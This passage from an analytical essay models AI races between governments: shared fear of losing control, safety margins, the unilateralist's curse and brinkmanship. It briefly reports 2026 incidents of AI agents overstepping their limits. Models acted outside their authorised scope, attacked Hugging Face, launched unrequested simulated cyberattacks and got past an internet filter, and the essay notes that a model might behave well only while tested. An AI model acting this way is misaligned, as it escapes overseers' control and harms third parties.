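| 15% | Pause, if they trust each other | 0.50 |
| 5% | Race | 0.23 |
| 1% | Race | 0.45 |

The method that reduces the risk to 5% does the most harm. It is good enough to start a race between states that had been holding back, but too weak to make the race safe. If the states had already been racing, each at −0.33, either method would have been a great improvement. So it makes sense to share even a partial solution with a rival that is racing, but to be more careful with one that is holding back, ideally by first agreeing that the pause will continue.

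Sharing may also help a trailing state catch up, since alignment methods can make AI systems more useful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this can lower or raise the shared risk. If the states are highly adversarial and the trailing state is not far behind, it will gamble on an unsafe technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately adversarial, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it could add to the danger. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing might fit either description, depending on how each government sees the other at the time.

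Fudenberg and Koh are more encouraging about safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their game, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because the safe limit on AI development rises faster and a company that stays within it gives up less. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when that research moves almost as fast as AI development.

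These findings are compatible, because safety research can give a government a reason to wait if it expects a solution soon, or to race if it thinks it already has one. Sharing steady progress, and being honest about what remains unsolved, would therefore be less disruptive than announcing a breakthrough.

None of this does much to reduce fear of dominance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If every company had to publish its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Publishing safety methods would not have this effect, because a company could still win by being faster. But governments that restrict chip sales are unlikely to give a rival their best capability research.

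Gan also finds that safety work is a poor substitute for going slower. In an illustrative scenario where racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, reduces the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research reduces it to 4.1%. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, and 75% is at the high end of the range Gan considers. Still, they suggest that two governments that share their safety methods should also agree on a pace of development.

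### What could feed the belief in 2026

No government has said that alignment is solved, but some recent work could encourage a government to think it is. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do alignment research. Developers have also rated the risk from some of their models as "low". An official under pressure to win might conclude from this that present systems are safe and that AI will make later ones safe.

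A low risk rating for a current model is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. The current model may be safe partly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, which will stop being true as models improve. Automated research is more relevant because it might keep up with the systems it is meant to control. But somebody has to check the automated researchers' work, and if other AI systems do the checking, the government has to trust that those systems are aligned before it can conclude that alignment has been solved.

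Hendrycks and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that controlling a recursion has to be a continuing process rather than a puzzle researchers can solve once. They compare it to steering a large institution, which can drift from its mission even if its founders designed it well. A claim to have solved alignment would at best apply to the systems that existed at the time.

Suppose a method really does reduce the risk to 1%, but only for one generation of AI, and a recursion runs through 20 generations. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing control at some point is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. That is higher than the 15% the government started with, and it lowers the cooperation threshold from 38 to about 1.1. A government that understood this would have as much reason to hold back as before. The danger is that it would mistake the 1% for the risk of the whole recursion.

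A builder could reply that it has found a good process rather than a fixed solution, and that automated researchers will improve the safeguards at every step. This is a better claim and could turn out to be true, but rivals would find it even harder to check because it is a forecast of how well the process will work on systems that don't exist yet.

Other evidence from 2026 weighs against confidence that alignment is solved. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorised to work in. A model that oversteps its instructions in a test is far from a runaway superintelligence, but one would expect a solution to alignment at least to keep models within their instructions.

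The decision also shows that test results can still outweigh a company's commercial interest in releasing a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it ended. Such news is also useful to foreign governments. As long as American companies keep reporting that their models have failed alignment tests, Beijing has some reason to think that Washington doesn't believe the problem is solved. If the reports stopped, Beijing would have to work out whether the models were now passing or the companies were keeping failures secret.

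## Leaders who want dominance or accept extreme risk

A leader can believe that superintelligence might escape control and be a catastrophe for everybody, and still decide to build it. Some leaders want to dominate other countries for its own sake, some would rather die than live under an enemy, and some gamble because they are already losing and the safe choice would make the loss certain. The shared-fear argument implies that such leaders aren't frightened enough, but because their motives differ, the same threat will not work equally well on all of them.

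### How much risk a leader would accept

Suppose that racing always brings dominance unless the leader loses control of the AI. Let the leader's payoff be 1 for dominance, 0 for catastrophe, and u for not racing. If the chance of losing control is r, the expected payoff from racing is 1 − r, so the leader races if r is below 1 − u. This scale differs from the earlier one, where total defeat was 0 and catastrophe was −C.

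| Leader | What happens without racing | u | Highest risk the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with things as they are | A good status quo | 0.9 | 10% |
| Wants dominance for itself | The same status quo | 0.5 | 50% |
| Expects to lose to a rival | Subordination | 0.1 | 90% |
| Would rather die than be subordinated | Subordination | Below 0 | Any |

Within a month, a contented leader could become one who expects to lose. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, the contented leader holds back. If intelligence reports then suggest that a rival is about to win, the same leader will accept a risk of up to 90%. The leader is still just as afraid of losing control, but fear of the rival's dominance cancels the effect. The leader doesn't need to be sure that the rival will win. If the rival has a chance q of winning, holding back is worth 0.9 − 0.8q, so at a 15% risk the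 leader races once q is above about 6%.

This depends on the leader thinking subordination is nearly as bad as catastrophe. On the earlier scale, a leader who puts subordination at 0.1 has a C of only about 0.11. A leader with C = 10 would put subordination at 0.91 and accept a risk of only 9% to avoid it. The calculation also leaves out the chance of racing and losing, which makes racing less attractive, and the chance that the rival's AI escapes, which makes holding back less attractive.

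Reassurance won't dissuade a leader who wants dominance for its own sake, because they aren't responding to a threat. But such a leader still has reason to fear a catastrophe that would leave nothing to rule. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not promise that a nuclear chain reaction could be kept under control. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer's recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. The story comes from Speer's memoir, and Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for largely logistical reasons, so it doesn't show that this fear restrained Hitler.

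### "Better dead than Red" and Compton's limit

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some officials to reason like the leader who would rather die. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit" risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They compare several states taking such risks to Russian roulette. If three states each took an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%.

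Slogans are weak evidence of what people would actually do. Many people who repeated this one probably hoped that if they sounded ready to die, they would never have to make the choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the slogan with Arthur Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and want states to stay near that limit. The figure is poorly sourced. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower.

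The physicist Kent (2003) explains in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no known calculation could have produced Compton's figure. The Manhattan Project's own report argued that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but gave no probability. When Kent enquired in 2000, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe also thought it far too large. An addendum to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

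Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent is more inclined to believe Buck, because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look as if he had risked the planet. If Kent is right, we can learn from the figure roughly what risk a senior official thought he could accept, but not what the actual risk was.

Bethe told Horgan that the fear arose in 1942 and that Robert Oppenheimer took it to Compton then. Germany was still undefeated, and the Americans had reason to fear a German bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues place the fear later, after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the scientists no longer had a rival to beat and could be careful. Buck quotes Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is the opposite of "Better dead than Red." On the scale in the table, someone who would accept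 a risk of only three in a million to avoid subordination puts the value of subordination at 0.999997.

If Buck's account is accurate, the episode supports the shared-fear argument more strongly than Hendrycks and colleagues claim, because Compton was prepared to lose to a terrible enemy. But Buck published his words 14 years after the war, when Compton knew that Germany had lost and that the atmosphere had not caught fire, and he never had to act on them.

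Compton's limit is also less cautious than it sounds. Kent calculates that to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of global catastrophe could be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if we gave no weight to future generations. He was writing about particle colliders in peacetime, and a government in a race would probably reject the comparison.

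### What research finds about leaders facing losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known theory of why people gamble when they are losing. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have, and take more risks to avoid a likely loss than to make a likely gain. In one experiment, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble was worse on average.

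Suppose, in the calculation above, that a leader used to a status quo of 0.9 now expects a decline to 0.5. A leader who simply compared averages would accept a 50% risk of catastrophe to win dominance instead. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices that 25 graduate students made between hypothetical gambles. By that formula, a leader who still judges outcomes against 0.9 would accept a risk of about 59%. Applying the formula to human extinction is a stretch, but the difference is small compared with the jump from 10% to 90% when the alternative changes from a good status quo to subordination, so a leader's position may matter more than their psychology.

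The laboratory evidence is strong. In 2020 a large team repeated the original experiments with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found most of the same patterns, though often weaker. There is less evidence about politicians, but Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) found that describing a choice in terms of losses strongly affected how much risk legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel took. Experience in office therefore may not prevent the effect.

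The evidence about war is weaker still. Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain decisions such as President Carter's failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. But they have to infer what the leader regarded as a loss, and in hindsight it is easy to pick a reference point that fits the decision. Studies of leaders' backgrounds avoid this problem. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely than others to start armed disputes, and Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that former rebels were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. These findings are averages over many leaders, so we can learn little from them about any one leader.

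The political scientist Hein Goemans offers a non-psychological explanation for why some leaders accept extreme risk. Some rulers expect prison, exile or death after any defeat, so they lose nothing personally by turning a modest defeat into a disastrous one. He used this to explain why Germany's leaders kept fighting in the First World War instead of seeking a moderate peace. Such a ruler could be terrified of superintelligence and still gamble on it, because losing to a rival would be fatal to them even if the technology stayed under control. None of this research studies leaders who thought they were risking everybody's life.

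### Mao, Castro and Japan

Mao (1957), in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He called this "very scary" but said that half of mankind would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within a century.

The speech doesn't show that Mao would have accepted the end of mankind for the sake of victory. In it he also said he wanted fifteen years of peace, and the war he described was one that the imperialists would impose. China had no atomic bomb, so he was not weighing whether to use one, and a weak country has reason to sound hard to frighten. He also disagreed with India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who had told him that nobody would survive a nuclear war.

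In January 1965, after China had tested a nuclear bomb, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that nuclear war was certainly not a good thing and that calling the bomb a "paper tiger" had been a figure of speech. According to Snow's *Interview with Mao*, Mao thought a few bombs would be enough for China because probably no nation dared to use them. He neither confirmed nor denied having said that China feared the bomb less than other countries did because of its large population.

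Mao's conduct in 1969 is better evidence. After border clashes that year, the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack. According to the American research organisation CNA, Mao and the rest of the central leadership had fled Beijing by mid-October, and on 18 October China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert for the only time in its history. A document from the National Security Archive shows that American analysts thought China's campaign against the Soviet Union was partly meant to strengthen unity at home but also reflected "genuine fear". Border talks reopened in October and ended the nuclear crisis, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

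Mao had talked calmly about losing half of mankind, but a threat to his own life and government could still frighten him. We can't tell from this what he would have risked for dominance, because he had no chance to gain it. Fear also made accidental nuclear war much more likely, according to CNA, which finds that Chinese leaders suspected the Soviets, on little reliable evidence, of using the talks to cover a surprise attack.

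Fidel Castro seems closer to the leader who would rather die than be subordinated. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, written on 26 October 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis, he warned the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that an American attack was almost certain within three days. He thought an air raid was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, that would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution.

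Readers have disagreed about what Castro was proposing. The Wilson Center's summary of his *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) describes the nuclear strike as retaliatory, because Castro made it conditional on an attack. Khrushchev read it as a proposal to strike first. In the reply printed in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he called the idea wrong. He wrote, "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," and said that Cuba would have burned before anyone else.

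Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, recalled Castro telling him in 1992 that he had known a nuclear war would destroy Cuba. If so, Castro was willing to recommend his own country's destruction when he thought the alternative was conquest. But he was giving advice about missiles he didn't control, which is easier than ordering a launch himself. He could also be cautious. Two days after the letter, he agreed to stop Cuban anti-aircraft batteries from firing while negotiations lasted, though he refused on principle to allow inspections.

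The Japanese leaders who decided on war in 1941 were in control of their forces. After Japan occupied southern Indochina that July, the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that the country would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation. They attacked even though they knew that American industry was far larger than theirs and that a long war would probably go badly.

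This is the strongest of the three cases, because the leaders acted on what they said. It fits prospect theory, since they preferred a dangerous gamble to a certain decline. It fits the simple calculation equally well, since people who think retreat is worth 0.1 will accept a poor chance of victory without any psychological bias. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right. The leaders also didn't think they were risking the end of mankind. They hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate, so even a disappointing war might have left them with something, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence would offer no chance of a settlement.

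### What can still deter such leaders

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires destabilising AI to be restricted to "rational actors". They want to stop the smuggling of AI chips partly to keep the chips away from rogue regimes and extremists. Controls on smuggling may work against a small state or a terrorist group, but they do nothing about a reckless leader who comes to power in a country that already has the chips.

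Rationality may not be enough for deterrence either. A leader who values subordination at 0.1 and runs an 80% risk of catastrophe to escape it is acting consistently. Hendrycks and Khoja find it unhelpful to test MAIM against the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, including rationality, and point out that nuclear deterrence has survived despite considerable strain on those assumptions. But MAIM depends on leaders' preferences as well as their rationality.

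Making the attempt likely to fail can deter even leaders who don't fear losing control, but some are harder to deter than others. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves a leader 0.05 worse off than not racing. If a contented leader, with u at 0.9, sees no risk of losing control, sabotage must work about two times in three to deter them. If they see a 15% risk, they are deterred without any sabotage. For a leader who expects subordination and sees no risk of losing control, sabotage must work about 95% of the time, and persuading them of a 15% risk lowers that figure only to about 94%. The fear on which the shared-fear argument relies therefore does very little to deter the leaders who are hardest to deter.

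If sabotage usually delays a project without stopping it, as Abecassis thinks, a 95% success rate would be hard to achieve. Delay still has some value against one dangerous leader, who may lose office or die before the project recovers, though the successor could be just as reckless.

A threat of punishment has to target something the leader values. The Soviet threat in 1969 worked on Mao because he wanted to survive and keep his government. It would have been less useful against a leader who was prepared to die, though such a leader might still care about a cause or a people. Khrushchev appealed to commitment to a cause in his reply to Castro, arguing that communists should lose as little as possible so that they could win later.

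Punishing a leader in advance can backfire, as the oil embargo did, because it makes the alternative to gambling worse. Cutting off a rival's AI chips could backfire in the same way if the rival concludes that it is about to fall behind permanently. In the calculation, lowering u from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the risk a leader will accept from 10% to 50%. A threat that applies only if the leader races avoids this problem, provided that stopping leads to an outcome the leader can accept. Offering such an outcome would do more to restrain a leader who dreads subordination than one who wants to subordinate others.

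Vague threats are also riskier with these leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity can help deterrence, citing American generals who have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would qualify. Rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. But a leader who is already losing might see the uncertainty as another chance that the gamble will succeed.

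Finally, a leader needs other people to carry out the decision, and some of them may be afraid. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry and infrastructure, and Speer obstructed the order with the help of local officials and industrialists. By then Hitler had nearly lost the war and could do little to reward or punish anyone. Subordinates who fear the outcome may still comply. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto warned Japan's prime minister in 1940 that he could promise success for only the first six months or a year of a war with America, and then planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

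Engineers on an AI project can resist its leader by refusing to work, leaking the plans or reporting a failed safety test. They might be more willing to do so than Yamamoto was if they thought the project's success would kill their own families. But in an intelligence recursion, AI systems would do most of the engineers' work, so a leader who had got that far would need far fewer people to cooperate.

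## Racing up to the point where control seems to end

Governments that fear losing control of AI can still race up to the point where they expect to lose it. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, and neither would knowingly build one. If both also think that AI will stay controllable through another two years of progress, each has a reason to keep advancing for those two years, because a government that stops earlier will have weaker AI than a rival that doesn't.

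The last stretch of progress before the limit may also be the hardest to give up. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its builder is most likely to lose control. If so, the most valuable progress is close to the limit, and keeping a wide safety margin means forgoing it.

### How two careful governments overshoot

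Neither government knows where the limit is. Suppose control would end after 24 months of further progress, and each government's scientists estimate this point with a typical error, σ, of six months. (This σ is unrelated to the one for luck in Roussel and colleagues' model.) The estimates are unbiased, so they are as likely to be too low as too high, and each government stops at its own. AI development continues to the higher estimate, because the government with that estimate keeps building after the other has stopped.

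| Number of builders | Average error of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one overshoots | Margin each needs to make that chance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.64σ |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 75% | 1.95σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 97% | 2.32σ |

In this example, two builders overshoot by more than three months on average, and five by about seven months, even though none of them is reckless. Each estimate has an even chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, for two builders and 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, for five.

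The margins in the last column work only if everyone keeps them. If one of two governments stops a year short of its estimate, giving up a year of progress, and the other keeps no margin, the chance that the limit is crossed falls only from 75% to 51%.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the governments don't pool their evidence. American and Chinese scientists read many of the same papers, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overshoot falls to 0.40σ and the chance of overshooting falls to 67%. If the two governments averaged independent estimates and both stopped at the result, they would still overshoot half the time. They would therefore need a safety margin, but the margin that limits the chance of overshooting to 5% would shrink from 1.95σ to 1.16σ.

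The estimates are also probably biased, since a government that wants to continue will prefer its more optimistic scientists. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as "frequently off target", and report that experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a misaligned system in time. They also warn that apparent success with alignment could make governments complacent. A government that crossed the limit without visible harm might conclude that the limit was further away.

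Even a government that knew exactly where the limit was might not be able to stop where it wanted. Developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, according to MIRI, and later training and better tools can make a finished model much more capable. One training run could therefore take a project from below the limit to well above it. A builder could also advance in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify sabotage, and a rival that waited for an obvious violation might then wait too long.

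### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study a more general form of this problem. They imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. When any member of a group can act alone like this, the member most optimistic about the outcome decides for the whole group.

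In their model, each agent sees the true value of an action plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent mistakenly acts about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. This happens even though they all want only the common good.

The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item at less. A race to the safe limit combines the two curses, because each government wants to win for itself but everyone suffers if the winner has misjudged the limit.

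Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend asking what an action would be worth if you turned out to be its most optimistic judge. In one version of their model, a single agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. By the same reasoning, a government that is still building after its rival has stopped should suspect that it has set the limit too far away. It would first need to know that the rival stopped out of caution and not for lack of chips.

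Agents can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February. Agreeing was easier for them than it would be for rival governments, because they mostly trusted one another and lost only some months of research.

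When any one agent can block an action, the curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic agent decides. This applies to the MAIM regime that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Suppose each government sabotages its rival's project once it thinks the project has passed the safe limit. If the sabotage always works, development stops at the lower of the two estimates, and the chance of overshooting falls from 75% to 25%. So a threat of sabotage can reduce the risk even when both governments are already afraid. But three times out of four, a government would be attacking a project that was still safe.

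### How much safety competitors choose

So far each government has treated its estimate of the limit as fixed and stopped there. But competitors may accept more danger to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much danger to accept. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

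Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance, at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Additional teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness, while cutting corners helps it as much as before.

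If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. At that level, the leader takes just enough risk to make it pointless for the second team to compete. A leader with a large lead can therefore be careful, but two teams that know they are level take no precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

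| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. If μ is 10, so that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

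The model doesn't measure fear separately, but a low enmity can represent it, because only the relative positions of victory, defeat and disaster matter. On the scale used in earlier examples, with the winner taking everything, a government with C = 3 places defeat three-quarters of the way from disaster to victory, so its e is 0.25. If two teams that know everything are both this afraid, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 12%. But if they are exactly level, they still take no precautions, however afraid they are, because the smallest cut in safety decides who wins.

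### What rivals know about each other

That last result depends on the team with the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck. Decisiveness, m, measures how reliably a small lead results in victory. For two states that know they are equally capable, the paper's payoff formula implies a safety level of 2/(m × e), again up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this to three levels of fear, but these calculations are not in the paper. An m of 10 corresponds to the amount of luck in most of the earlier examples.

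| Both states' fear | Chance of disaster, m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| C = 3 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| C = 10 | 0% | 0% | 45% |

Fear makes both states safer in every column, but the effect shrinks as the race becomes more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and developers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was raising its spending on speed faster than its spending on safety. If AI follows the same path, two governments could be careful for years and then become careless in the last few months without becoming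 any less afraid.

It also matters whether the losing side's carelessness adds to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when safety depends on both of them, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that states hold back more readily if a second racer adds a risk. The findings differ because each racer in the earlier example brought its own 15% risk, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues divide responsibility for a single risk between the two states.

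Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of capabilities an information hazard because it usually increases the danger in their model. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect depends on the gap between states, which compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability and cut safety to win when they learn they are close. In their main simulation, open information about capabilities is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

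They support this with two historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, thinking itself far behind, rapidly built intercontinental missiles. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race, but it started another when the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space. These examples illustrate the model more than they test it, since there was no threat of missiles or satellites escaping their builders' control.

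Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on information about capabilities, but governments can also exchange information about danger. Near the end of a race, governments might do best to share evidence about where control ends while keeping their own progress secret. This would be difficult in practice, because a rival can learn from a test in which a model escapes its restrictions how capable the model is, as well as how dangerous.

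### Using the shared danger as pressure

A government can also go near the limit on purpose, to frighten its rival into giving way. The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic, brinkmanship, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper further down, where either side might slip and drag the other along. No sane government could credibly threaten to jump, but it could credibly move further down the slope and so raise the risk that both sides fall.

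A government could do this with AI by continuing to build near the limit and offering to stop in return for concessions, for example over chip exports or Taiwan. If giving way is as bad as total defeat, a government that is sure its rival will yield will accept a risk of up to 1/(1 + C), which is 50% when C = 1 and 9% when C = 10. The more frightened government gives way first, so the other has a reason to keep pressing. Two governments that both have C = 10 might each run a risk of several per cent in the hope that the other will yield. The tactic depends on shared fear, because a rival that sees no danger won't feel pressure to make concessions.

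AI would be a worse subject for brinkmanship than nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, a government gains little from escalating except pressure on its opponent. In an AI race it also gets better AI, so it might keep going after the pressure had worked. AI advances are also harder to reverse than a deployment like the one in Cuba, where Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles, because researchers can't unlearn how to build a system. And if the two governments disagree about where the risk of losing control begins, one may intend a step as a warning while the other sees only a competitor getting ahead.

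### What AI companies did near their own limits

AI companies have published limits of their own, and in 2026 two of the leading companies had to decide what to do about them.

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version refuses requests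 for advanced hacking help, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities.

Reaching the limit therefore changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it. This is reasonable if the main danger is that criminals will use the model, because a company can choose its users, but less reassuring if the model might do harm by itself. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that British officials tested an early version with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it carried out an attack nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

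In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved Astra's successor.

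On either account, OpenAI stopped after its agents had gone too far, as one would expect if builders find the limit by crossing it. But it stopped twice without waiting for its competitors to stop, which counts against the view that no competitor can ever risk stopping alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. But Anthropic did not give up pausing altogether. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

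### From companies to governments

These episodes show that developers can stop training their best models and start again weeks later, so a government that wanted a pause could order one. We can learn less from them about whether governments would do so. The episodes also suggest that governments will struggle to tell where the limit is, since they would have to rely on the same experts who were surprised by their own systems in 2026.

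Companies and governments race for different reasons. Aguirre thinks companies want a share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output, while governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but it doesn't expect a competitor to conquer it. If companies are reluctant to stop, governments may be even more reluctant, because they have more to lose. But a government can change the competition in ways a company can't, by ordering all its companies to stop at once, negotiating with foreign governments or threatening sabotage.

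We also can't infer from a company's pause how much it fears losing control of a superintelligence, because after its agents have broken into another company's systems, it has lawsuits, regulators and customers to worry about too. And China could gain little from a two-week pause, so OpenAI's decision in August didn't test whether Washington would accept a pause long enough to put the American lead at risk.

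## Whether a government's stated fear can be believed

Any government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to say it fears superintelligence, even if it doesn't. The rival knows this and may ignore the claim. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and a liar can make them as easily as an honest person.

### Why everyone says the same thing

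A government's fear affects both what it does and what it wants its rival to believe. The table and calculations below extend Roussel and colleagues' model and don't come from their paper. They again use two equal rivals, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk from racing.

| The government's C | What it does | What it wants its rival to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races whatever the rival does | That it will hold back if the rival does |
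| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Holds back if it expects the rival to | The truth |
| Above 8.9 | Holds back whatever the rival does | That it will race if the rival does |

The government in the middle row can honestly say that it will hold back if the other side does. Governments in the top and bottom rows will say the same thing, so a rival can't tell from the statement which kind of government it is dealing with.

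### How much confidence a pause requires

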